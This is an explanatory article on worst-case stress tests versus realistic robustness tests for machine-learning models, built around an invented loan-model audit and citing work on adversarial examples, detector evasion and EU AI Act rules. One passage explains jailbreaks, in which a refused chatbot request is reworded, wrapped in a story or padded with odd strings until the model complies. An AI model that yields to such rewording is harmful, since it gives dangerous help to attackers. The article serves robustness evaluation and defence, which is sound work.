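# Worst-case stress tests and realistic variation in evaluating AI robustness

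## What extreme tests and realistic tests measure

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs change in ways that should make no difference. A credit-scoring model should not reverse a decision because the applicant rounded an income to the nearest hundred, and an image classifier should still recognise a panda in a slightly grainy photograph. Two kinds of robustness test are common. An extreme test, or worst-case stress test, searches the changes that the auditor allows for the one that most degrades the model's performance. A realistic test samples changes as they occur in use, or as the auditor expects them to occur, and counts the failures. The same model can fail a few per cent of the time on a realistic test and most of the time on an extreme one without either measurement being wrong.

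### Changes, attacks and threat models

An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers that record the brightness of each colour in each pixel. An input change, or "perturbation", alters some of those numbers. In the usual example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), an attacker adds a faint, calculated pattern to a picture of a panda, and the classifier GoogLeNet then labels it a gibbon with high confidence. The pattern shifts each value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, which is too little for a person to see.

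For every pixel value, the attacker computes whether a slightly higher number would raise or lower the model's error, then moves all the values by the same tiny amount, each in its harmful direction. These small changes have a large effect because they are coordinated. If a model adds up 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of plus or minus 1, and every input moves by 0.01, the total shifts by 10 when all the moves push it the same way. When their directions are random, most of the moves cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 0.3. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried the method on a basic model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, for which it finds the exact worst change rather than an approximation. When each pixel could move by up to a quarter of the brightness scale, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

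Letters can't be changed by tiny fractions, so changes to text take other forms. Someone typing a prompt for an image generator may hit a few wrong keys. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes a test of this kind, in which researchers altered characters in a prompt and compared the pictures generated before and after. An attacker can change the text more freely. If a chatbot refuses a request for dangerous instructions, the attacker can reword the request, wrap it in a story or add odd strings of characters until the chatbot complies. This technique is known as a jailbreak.

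The perturbation set is all the changes that a test allows. For images it is often a box, meaning that no pixel may change by more than some small amount ε. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that this choice relies on the assumption that a small change leaves the true answer the same. Limiting the test to small changes is not always right. A malware author can rewrite a program as heavily as they like, as long as it still does its harm, so the set for malware has to contain every rewrite that preserves the malicious behaviour.

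A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about an attacker, which Carlini and colleagues divide into goals, knowledge and capabilities. A dishonest loan applicant's goal is approval, so a change that gets him wrongly rejected doesn't help him. He probably knows the form but little about the model, which is called "black-box" access. Someone with "white-box" access can inspect the model's internals. The applicant's capabilities are limited to changing the fields he fills in. An attack is any procedure for finding a harmful change within such assumptions. The panda method needs white-box access because it uses the model's own calculations to find the harmful direction for each pixel.

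A realistic test of ordinary errors needs a distribution that describes which changes occur and how often, rather than an attacker. Getting this distribution right can be just as hard as defining the attacker.

### Two traditions

Carlini and colleagues cite research on deliberately misleading inputs from as early as 2004, but the current wave began in 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and constructed them for every network they studied. Testing on degraded data developed separately. Speech recognition researchers have had public sets of noisy test audio since 2000, because street noise and background chatter are always there. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) is the standard reference for images. It applies 15 kinds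 of damage, including snow, fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each. Related work tests for distribution shift, where the data in use come from a different source than the training data, such as scans from a new hospital. These areas of research have since merged to some extent. For example, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) covers small perturbations, distribution shifts and jailbreaks in one dissertation.

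Test sets of common damage are only partly realistic. Hendrycks and Dietterich generated their snow and fog with algorithms, and their summary score weights all 15 kinds of damage equally. This designed mix may differ a good deal from the conditions a particular camera is exposed to in a particular city.

### A maximum and an average

Write *x* for an input, *y* for its correct output, *f* for the model, δ for a change and Δ for the perturbation set. Let the symbol **1**{…} equal 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false. The worst-case failure rate is

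$$W=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big].$$

A worst-case test scores each input 1 if the model fails under the most harmful allowed change and 0 if it does not, then averages the scores over the inputs. An input therefore scores 1 if even one allowed change makes the model fail, regardless of how many others would too.

The typical failure rate replaces the maximum with a second average, over changes drawn from a stated distribution *r*:

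$$T=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big].$$

In words: pick an input at random, pick a change at random, and ask how likely the model is to fail. The same idea applied to one input gives its probabilistic robustness, the probability that the output stays correct under a random change:

$$PR(x)=\Pr_{\delta\sim r}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

If 3 in every 100 random changes to an application lead to a wrong decision, the application's probabilistic robustness is 0.97. The typical failure rate is 1 minus the average probabilistic robustness over all inputs.

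Suppose each input can be changed in 1,000 equally likely ways, and exactly one of them breaks the model. The same model then has a worst-case failure rate of 100% and a typical failure rate of 0.1%. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose an intermediate measure that counts an input as a failure only if more than a chosen share of the random changes break it. With that share set at 1%, the model in this example would have a perfect score.

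Real networks can come close to such extremes. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Tailored changes with an average size of 0.065 made it misclassify every image in its training set. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of the images.

An average cannot exceed the maximum over the same changes, so *T* is at most *W* if the perturbation set includes every change the distribution can produce. Otherwise, *T* can exceed *W*. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) tested three credit models on loans from the US platform Lending Club. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a repaid loan above a defaulted one, which was about 0.90 on unaltered data. Attacks that could move each field by a tenth of its range lowered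 the score to between 0.86 and 0.87. Random noise, which moved some values to their minimum or maximum, lowered it to between 0.855 and 0.864. The noise lowered the scores about as much as the attacks did because it could move a field much further.

Whether the maximum is taken inside or outside the average also affects the result. Hendrycks and Dietterich define adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy that a small change δ can produce over the distribution of inputs, with the minimum outside the average. Read literally, this means the same δ applies to every input. In the formula for *W*, each input has its own worst change, so the failure rate is at least as high and can be much higher.

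A maximum is also harder to measure than an average. Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred or a few thousand random draws are often enough to estimate an average, but that no such shortcut exists for a maximum. An auditor has to search for the maximum and may not find it.

### An invented audit of 1,000 loan applications

The following audit is invented. A lender uses a model to approve or reject loans, and an auditor has 1,000 past applications for which the correct decision is known. She tests the model on the applications as filed and then under three sets of changes, each contained in the next:

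- Ordinary changes are the slips that turn up in daily business, such as a mistyped postcode, a rounded income or an out-of-date balance. She draws one at random for each application.
- Feasible changes are all those that could occur in practice, whether by error or because an applicant wants the loan badly enough to shade the truth.
- The broad set lets any field move within a fixed numerical limit, whether or not anyone could bring that about.

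The feasible set and the broad set also include changing nothing. We assume that the auditor can check every allowed change in each set and so finds the true worst one, which is seldom possible in real audits.

The audit also relies heavily on the assumption that no change alters the correct decision. Only the applicant's record changes, while her true income and debts stay the same. If her income really doubled, approval might become the right answer, and a model that switched to it would not have failed.

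| Test (invented audit) | Wrong decisions | Share | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications as filed | 50 | 5% | How often is the model wrong on clean records? |
| One random ordinary change each | 70 | 7% | How often is it wrong when records contain everyday slips? |
| Worst feasible change | 240 | 24% | For how many applications could some real error or manipulation produce a wrong decision? |
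| Worst change in the broad set | 620 | 62% | For how many does any change within the numerical limit produce one? |

All four percentages are correct. The 7% is an estimate of the typical failure rate, and a new set of random draws would change it slightly. The 24% and the 62% are both worst-case failure rates that differ only in the perturbation set used.

The model gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong as filed, but most readers of the headline "Loan model fails 62% of the time" would think it gets 620 wrong. Others might conclude that a cheat has a 62% chance of success, although 380 of the 620 failures appear only under changes that could never happen. Even the 24% figure overstates what cheats can gain, because it includes the 50 applications that the model gets wrong anyway, and also changes that turn a deserved approval into a rejection, which no applicant wants.

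Reported alone, the 7% figure would be just as misleading as the headline figure. It describes random mistakes, but applicants' misstatements stop being random once they learn which one works.

Definitions of probabilistic robustness differ on what counts as a failure. Zhao counts a changed input as a failure if the model's output differs from its output on the original input. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this property, counts it as a failure if the output differs from the true label. Suppose the 50 applications that the invented model gets wrong as filed all stay wrong after their random change. Then only 20 decisions have changed, and the failure rate is 2% by Zhao's definition and 7% by *PRBench*'s. The formulas above use the true label, because consistency doesn't help an applicant who is wrongly rejected both times.

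*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the deterministic defences it covers had close to 0% robustness against attackers with full knowledge of the defences. It adds that this result does not mean the defences lack practical value.

The invented audit closely resembles a real study, *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which attacked neural networks trained on financial records. It first ran the attacks without regard for feasibility, then required each altered record to remain valid and let the attacker change only the fields within reach. Without these restrictions, an attack can produce a payment card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard, or a monthly instalment that does not follow from the loan's amount, interest rate and term. The study's score measures how well a model picks out the rare bad cases, and higher is better.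 On IEEE-CIS, a set of online transactions, the score was 0.433 on unaltered data, 0.075 under the unrestricted attack and 0.412 under the restricted one. An auditor who published only the 0.075 would make the model look broken, even though it held up fairly well against a feasible version of the attack.

On Lending Club loans, however, the restrictions made no difference. The score fell from 0.308 to 0.105 under both the unrestricted and the restricted attack. Zeng and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that borrowers can alter much of what the loan model relies on, whereas fraudsters can't alter most of the useful signal in the transaction data. These scores come from one ten-step attack, so the true worst cases may be worse. For a model like the Lending Club one, the gap between 24% and 62% in the invented audit might disappear.

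## Deciding whether an extreme test is justified

Before running an extreme test, an auditor has to decide which claim the result should support. The lender in the invented audit may want to say that clerical slips rarely change its decisions, or that applicants can't get a loan by lying. Random sampling is enough to test the claim about slips, and the worst-case rates of 24% and 62% have almost no bearing on it. To test the claim about lying, the auditor has to search for lies that would get a loan approved.

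### Three reasons to look for the worst case

Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons for studying a model's worst case: someone may attack the system, inputs that nobody foresaw may occur by chance, and researchers may want to know how far machines still fall short of people.

An attack is likely if somebody gains from the model's mistakes, as spammers and malware authors do. Some attackers in the literature are less plausible. Researchers often imagine someone tricking self-driving cars into misreading road signs, but Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that such a person may have little financial motive.

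The argument about chance needs no attacker. Suppose a system fails at random once in a billion uses. The probability that a million random trials include at least one failure is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.001,$$

or just under 0.1%. In about 999 cases out of 1,000, the auditor sees a million correct outputs and can't tell this system from one that never fails. She would need about 3 billion trials for a 95% chance of seeing a single failure. A search may find one much sooner, because it keeps moving the input towards something that the model handles worse.

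Whether such a rare failure matters depends on how often people use the system. A lender that decides 10,000 applications a year would see a one-in-a-billion failure once every 100,000 years on average. But if 100,000 cars each analyse ten camera images a second for an hour a day, they process 3.6 billion images daily, and the same failure rate produces three or four errors a day.

Carlini and colleagues also take a powerful attacker's failure to break a system as strong evidence that chance won't break it either. This inference holds only if the attacker could make all the changes that can occur by chance. The noise in the Lending Club experiments went beyond what the attacks were allowed to do, so a model that had survived those attacks could still have failed under the noise.

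Extreme tests can serve a scientific purpose by comparing how models and people make decisions. Carlini and colleagues point out that small changes to an input can reduce a model's accuracy to that of random guessing, even on tasks where it normally beats humans, which suggests that it makes decisions very differently from people. People who see a picture only briefly seem to be fooled by some of these changes too. This comparison is a good reason for a laboratory to run extreme tests, but it gives little reason to a lender, which doesn't claim that its model reasons like a loan officer.

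The reason for running a test affects its design. Carlini and colleagues contrast a spam filter whose attackers can't inspect the model with the vision system of a self-driving car. A test of the filter should imitate what spammers can do, but there is no particular person to imitate when testing the car's worst-case behaviour.

### Why attackers call for a search

A model's average performance under random changes is a poor guide to its performance against an attacker, because attackers don't choose changes at random. Ian Goodfellow makes this point in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). The paper criticises most security arguments for extreme tests, but Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with his colleagues in a subsection of his own. He writes that in security it matters whether errors are easy to find, whether many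 models share them and whether an attacker can repeat them, and that the share of all possible inputs that produce errors is usually irrelevant.

His example is the method behind the panda picture. The method picks one point from the infinitely many in the box of allowed changes. Random sampling would almost never land on that point, so the point contributes nothing to an average. But an attacker can calculate it in one step, and on most undefended models it causes an error with very high probability.

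A weakness in one copy of a model is also a weakness in every other copy. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, describes how outsiders got past Cylance's antivirus program. The program kept a list of harmless software to avoid false alarms. The outsiders studied the product to work out which strings of text the list relied on, then pasted those strings into malicious files so that the detector would pass them as harmless. Anyone could buy a home copy and take it apart to find the same trick. Raff and colleagues are sceptical about most attacks of this kind, but they accept that here the company had few options other than making the model more robust.

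Attackers can also automate their attempts. *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analyses a 2021 competition in which contestants had to disguise ten phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Contestants could see only the score each of seven detectors gave a page. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. One of these teams sent 9,982 queries, mostly automatically and probably with little human effort.

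Carlini and colleagues add that defenders shouldn't rely on secrecy. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from 19th-century cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works. A defender can still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. The inner workings of a loan model don't qualify, because the lender can't retrain the model every time a former employee reveals them.

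### Whether real attackers behave this way

Gilmer and colleagues accept that attackers exist, but they ask anyone who justifies a test on security grounds to name at least one real system in which somebody would plausibly carry out the attack. Many of the usual examples do badly by this standard. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A forger could alter a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger amount, but a teller who looks at the image will see the mismatch and reverse the payment, so an ordinary forgery may be the better choice. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real system whose attacker needs a change that no human could notice and found none.

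This objection doesn't always favour a milder test. Pirates who stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. A test that allows only tiny changes to each pixel would miss these changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested a leading defence for handwritten digits that was built to withstand small changes. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered the background of each image as much as they liked while leaving the digit readable.

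Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, suggest asking three questions about any proposed attack. What does the attacker need before starting? If an attacker had it, would that indicate a larger security problem elsewhere, such as weak passwords or a data leak? Do ordinary security measures already deal with that problem? They apply these questions to a published attack on software that flags suspicious access to patient records. The attack assumes a doctor or nurse who knows the detection model completely and makes extra requests to hide an illicit one. Hospital staff would be unlikely to know this much unless they worked in IT, and someone in IT could bypass the detector.

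The attacker also needs to know who else has been looking at records. With the whole log of requests, the published attack hid its illicit request 77% of the time and kept all its covering requests from being flagged. With partial knowledge, the rates fell to 70% and 25%. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that even partial knowledge meant seeing about 24,700 requests a week. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would see about 140.

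The best-known evidence on what attackers do comes from Apruzzese and colleagues, who wanted to find out whether criminals use gradients, the calculation behind the panda attack. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then studied a security company's phishing detector, which in July 2022 marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about half of these pages until they had 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to confuse the detector. Criminals had used simple tricks, such as changing the style of the impersonated company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping images (20).

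Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that gradients probably played no part, but they admit that nobody can tell for certain from the finished page. A slide near the end of their 2023 presentation read "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample also has a gap that matters for this dispute, because it contains only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. If a page had fooled the detector completely, the detector would have confidently labelled it "harmless" and the analysts would never have seen it.

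An extreme test that uses gradients can be justified even if criminals never compute one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses this issue by describing an attacker who tries random alterations, keeps the best one and repeats. Such an attacker is still searching for a harmful change, only less efficiently. An auditor may use gradients just to save time, without predicting that anyone else will use them.

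The evidence suggests that outsiders sometimes search much less efficiently than attackers who can see inside the model. Academic papers have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries for attackers who can't see inside an image classifier, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds such attacks less effective against real cloud services and attributes the difference to several common mistakes in the earlier experiments. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. In some settings, outsiders can barely search at all. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that companies don't build network intrusion detectors for outsiders to query, so attackers can only make simple changes without feedback.

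Raff and colleagues also examined eight attacks that others had described as practical or "real-world". They took most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and left out cases that relied on human effort alone. Six of the eight came from researchers or from third parties who disclosed a weakness to the company. One was a printed sticker for a hat that stops a face recognition system from identifying the wearer. Raff and colleagues note that wearing the sticker may draw more attention to a person than going without it.

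Only one of the eight cases was a theft by criminals. They used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass the face check at a Chinese government tax office and collected $77 million on fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues would have dealt with this by registering people in person or checking fingerprints, rather than trying to improve the face recognition model.

The sceptics have shown that many published attacks are impractical and that real attackers prefer methods that take little effort, but not that real attackers don't search. Phishers, spammers and pirates all try things until something works, and Raff and colleagues themselves expect attacks on models to become the easiest route once companies have closed the others. Trying things also takes less effort than it did in 2022, now that AI agents can do much of the work. For an auditor, the most useful part of the sceptics' case is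 Eykholt and colleagues' question about what the attacker needs to begin with, which for a loan applicant is only the application form.

### Weighing attacks against ordinary errors

Training a model to withstand attacks can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary training, according to Raff and colleagues, and it usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs. They calculate when this is worthwhile. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks and *z* the accuracy lost by hardening the model. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the hardened model makes errors on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, the two models break even when

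$$z=pA.$$

If the unhardened model is 95% accurate and attacks affect 1% of inputs, *z* is 0.95 percentage points, so the hardened model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having.

Loans are a case where errors don't all cost the same. An ordinary borrower who should have been refused may still repay, or a court may make him. A fraudster may have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate. If an error on an attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary error, the same assumptions give

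$$z=\frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}.$$

With *k* = 10, the lender could accept a hardened model that is only about 86.3% accurate. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against hardening, but they make an exception for banks and other financial institutions because the rewards for attackers are so high.

Gilmer and colleagues found a similar break-even point in an experiment on real models. One hardened model was better than the undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another was never the best choice, however common attackers were. Goodfellow considers it too optimistic in most cases to assume attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume they always are.

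These calculations are about whether to harden a model, which is a separate decision from whether to test it. They rest on the assumption that attacks on the ordinary model succeed, which an extreme test can check. If few attacks succeed, the lender saves the cost of hardening. If many succeed, the lender can still choose a cheaper remedy, such as checking payslips.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use the systems. Under paragraph 5, the systems must also be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's outputs, and providers must take measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate".

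Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, match paragraph 4 with what machine learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and paragraph 5 with adversarial robustness. They read paragraph 4, which covers accidents, as the stricter duty. A provider has more control over faults in its own system than over what attackers do, and the Act requires only that defences against attacks suit the circumstances and the risks. The Act also allows some risk to remain.

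A provider that runs only an extreme test therefore has little evidence that it meets paragraph 4, and one that samples only everyday errors has little evidence that it meets paragraph 5. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it doesn't prescribe either test or set a pass mark. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to declare robustness figures.

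The wording is hard to apply to the loan audit. An applicant who overstates her income is completing a form at the lender's request, so she isn't obviously an "unauthorised third party". If she isn't one, her misstatement might count as an inconsistency under paragraph 4. A lender can avoid the question by testing for both.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply to them yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, amends the Act. According to the National Law Review, it moves the start date for credit assessment and other stand-alone high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

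### Four questions and a written justification

An auditor can settle most cases by answering four questions.

1. Does anyone gain from a wrong output, and can that person influence the input? If an attacker would need access that also opens an easier route to the same goal, the easier route deserves attention first.
2. How many attempts can an attacker make, and can other people reuse one that works? If one change in 1,000 works and the attacker picks changes at random, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 3,000 attempts give 95%. A low failure rate in a random test is little comfort when attempts are free.
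3. How much harm does a failure do, and can anyone undo it? A rejected applicant can appeal. A bank may never recover money that has gone abroad.
4. Are the failures that matter too rare to sample? To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below *r*, an auditor needs about 3/*r* random trials without a failure. For a rate of 1 in 100 that means 300 trials, which is easy. For 1 in a billion it means 3 billion.

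An extreme test is justified if someone has a motive and a way to attack the model, and can either make many attempts or do serious harm with a few. Even without an attacker, it is justified if a failure would be grave and too rare to sample. Otherwise, the money is better spent on a realistic test. An auditor who is unsure how common attacks are can have people carefully check a random sample of the model's past decisions, as Raff and colleagues suggest. This gives a rough upper limit on the share that were attacks.

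She should write down her answers before she sees any results, so that she can't choose the claim to suit the number. For the invented loan audit, the justification might read as follows:

This audit tests whether applicants who should be rejected can get a loan by misstating information on the form. Applicants gain from a wrong approval and control several of the fields that the model uses. One person can apply only a few times, but brokers file many applications and can pass on whatever works. The lender may not recover a loan once it is paid out. A random sample of clerical slips can't show whether deliberate misstatements would succeed, because applicants don't choose them at random. The auditor will therefore search for the most harmful change that an applicant could really make, and will count only wrong approvals. She will separately sample ordinary slips to estimate how often they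 lead to wrong decisions. She will not use the broad set of changes as evidence about fraud, because many of those changes could never occur. If the search finds misstatements that win approval, the lender will check the misstated fields against payslips or bank records before paying out.

The 24% in the hypothetical audit overstates what cheating applicants can gain. The auditor therefore has to repeat the search with only the changes applicants can make, and count the applications that should have been rejected but end up approved.

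## Setting the limits of the manipulation

The auditor is committed by the written justification for the loan audit to finding the most harmful change an applicant could really make. Before she searches for it, she has to decide which changes count as possible for an applicant.

### Why the search needs a limit

If a tester sets no limit on the changes she can make, she can take the form of an applicant who deserves rejection and replace its contents with those of an applicant the model approves. The model then approves the form, and she records a failure. Carlini and colleagues point out that an unlimited attack should always reach 100% success, because it can at least swap the input for a real example of another class. They use this to check the attack software, which must have a fault if its success rate is lower.

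This result is useless as a test of the model. Any model that approves some applications and rejects others has a failure rate of 100%, whether it is careful or careless. Only models that give everyone the same answer do better. A model that approves all 1,000 applications fails only on those that deserved rejection, however much the auditor alters the forms, so the test would rate it as more robust than a model that assesses each application carefully.

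For attacks with no limit on the size of the change, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting how large a change the attack needed instead of how often it succeeded. They also recommend plotting the success rate against the size of change allowed. Some limits are so loose that no model could pass the test. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each can move by 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey rectangle, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

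### Limits on size

The usual limit is a number ε that the size of the change may not exceed. To measure size, researchers use a norm, which turns a list of changes δ₁, δ₂, … into one number. Four are common:

- ℓ₀ counts the values that change.
- ℓ₁ adds up the sizes of the changes, Σ|δᵢ|.
- ℓ₂ is the straight-line distance, √(Σδᵢ²).
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, max|δᵢ|.

If three fields change by 3, −4 and 0, the change has an ℓ₀ size of 2, an ℓ₁ size of 7, an ℓ₂ size of 5 and an ℓ∞ size of 4. An ℓ∞ limit defines the box of allowed changes in image tests.

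Loan forms are awkward to measure in this way because a change of 3 means little for income in dollars but a lot for job length in years. Zeng and colleagues rescaled the numerical fields to standard deviations and let each vary by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. This doesn't work for categories such as home ownership. Software usually stores these with one-hot encoding, a row of columns with a 1 for the option that applies and a 0 for the others. Changing two of those columns by 0.1 can give an applicant 0.9 for renting and 0.1 for owning, which doesn't correspond to any answer on the form.

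Norms also match human judgement poorly. Gilmer and colleagues note that sliding a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but counts as a large change under any of these norms. One picture can look almost identical to the original while another at the same ℓ₂ distance from it looks badly damaged.

Carlini and colleagues defend norm limits because they are exact, and admit that withstanding attacks within those limits doesn't prove that a model is robust to realistic ones. But they think a model that fails under a norm limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. That is doubtful for tabular data, because the norm-limited attack ruined the performance of Zeng and colleagues' fraud model on online transactions, while the version restricted to feasible changes barely reduced it.

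### Limits on meaning and feasibility

A change should also preserve the correct answer. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) compares two attacks on a program that rates film reviews. One replaces words with synonyms, so that "poorly executed comedy" becomes "faintly executed comedy". The other swaps letters and produces "pKorly executed comedy". The paper classes the synonym attack as realistic and the letter attack as unrealistic. A proofreading service supported this classification, filtering out 87.4% of the successful letter attacks but only 7.3% of the successful synonym attacks. But proofreading doesn't check whether the meaning has stayed the same. Some readers would take "faintly executed" as milder criticism than "poorly executed", in which case a program could be right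 to raise its rating.

Feasibility rules exclude inputs that could not exist, and some apply to a single field. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a testing tool that treats a categorical field as invalid if any of its columns holds a value other than 0 or 1, if two options apply at once, or if none does.

Other rules link several fields. In the Lending Club data, an applicant can't have more open accounts than total accounts, and the monthly instalment has to match the loan's amount, length and interest rate. A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month costs about $332 a month. If an attack lowers the instalment to $300 and leaves the other three fields unchanged, the result is an impossible loan.

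A record can satisfy every written rule and still be impossible. Many malware detectors work from thousands of numbers computed from a program, rather than from the program itself. An attacker who alters those numbers needs a working program that produces the new values, and there may not be one. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore treat the written rules as necessary but not sufficient. The safer method is to alter the object itself. AIMED, the realistic malware attack in their study, modifies the program file and runs it in an isolated environment to check that it still works. This takes about 45 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for an attack that only alters the numbers.

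### What the attacker can submit

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five classes according to what they may submit.

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None found in a real system |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Getting a compromising picture of a particular person past a filter |
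| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | Walking past guards and a face recognition camera in disguise |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The attacker has to start from an input he didn't choose in the first two classes, but can build one from scratch in the other three.

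A loan applicant who overstates his income is closer to the non-suspicious class than to the attackers who alter a given input. He does have a true income to start from, but the lender never sees a truthful version of the form. Gilmer and colleagues make this point about disguises, where the attacker's real face is a meaningful starting point only if the defender saw it before he put the disguise on. The applicant can therefore claim any income that is believable for his job, and a rule that he may overstate it by at most 10% would have no basis. The paperwork that the lender asks for is what limits him.

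The attacker also can't change every field. Zeng and colleagues assume that borrowers can influence what they report about themselves but can't freely modify credit-bureau records or the lender's internal risk scores. They rightly treat this limit separately from feasibility. On the online transactions, keeping records valid throughout the search increased the number of usable attacks, but locking the fields the attacker can't change then reduced it.

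### Shifting a whole population

An auditor can also limit how much the applicants change as a group. She may want to know how a model would behave if everyone were more heavily in debt, without inventing a population that looks nothing like the lender's customers. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes, 2026) offers a method based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least movement of records needed to turn one population into another. The paper's version counts each record's movement as the square of the distance it travels.

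They mention the debt-to-income ratio of loan applicants as an example. With invented figures, the method works as follows:

1. The auditor finds the field's mean, *m*, and its 95th percentile, *q*. Suppose that debts average 20% of income and that the 95th percentile is 40%.
2. She picks a stress level τ between 0 and 1 and sets a target mean of *t* = *m* + τ(*q* − *m*). With τ = 0.5, the target is 30%. Negative levels work the same way towards the 5th percentile.
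3. Of all the populations with a mean of 30%, she finds the one closest to the original.
4. She runs the model on the new population and records how its decisions change, then repeats the test at other stress levels.

The third step has a simple answer. If record *i* moves by *dᵢ*, the moves must average *c* = 10 percentage points, and the cost is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^2=c^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (d_i-c)^2.$$

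The last term is zero only when every record moves by the same amount. Every applicant's ratio therefore rises by 10 points, for example from 5% to 15% or from 38% to 48%, and the Wasserstein distance is 10 points.

The paper's introduction describes a search for the worst population within a fixed distance. The method is milder because it fixes a target mean and finds the smallest shift that reaches it, rather than the most harmful shift. The auditor sets the severity, and percentiles keep the target mean within the range of ordinary values. In the experiments, brightening clothing pictures changed almost 20% of a classifier's labels, while darkening them had little effect. Shifting the average age or education in census data changed nearly 10% of the predictions about who earned over $50,000.

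For a loan model, the method has two weaknesses. Adding 10 points to everyone's debt-to-income ratio without changing their debts or incomes makes the records inconsistent. And if an applicant's debts really did rise, rejecting her might be right, so a changed decision isn't necessarily a failure. Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes acknowledge that they can't calculate error rates, because nobody knows the correct answers for the shifted records. The method is still useful for measuring how sensitive a model is.

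### How realism rules change the results

Requiring altered inputs to be valid can eliminate most of an attack's successes. In the master's dissertation *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, Silva (2025) used an earlier version of AURORA to attack two models that sort network traffic into normal use and three kinds of cyberattack, testing them on 25 samples from each of the four classes. Two strong attacks changed 73% and 76% of the predictions of one model, which was built from decision trees. When Silva rounded the altered values to whole numbers where necessary and forced each category back to a single option, the rates fell to 9% and 5%.

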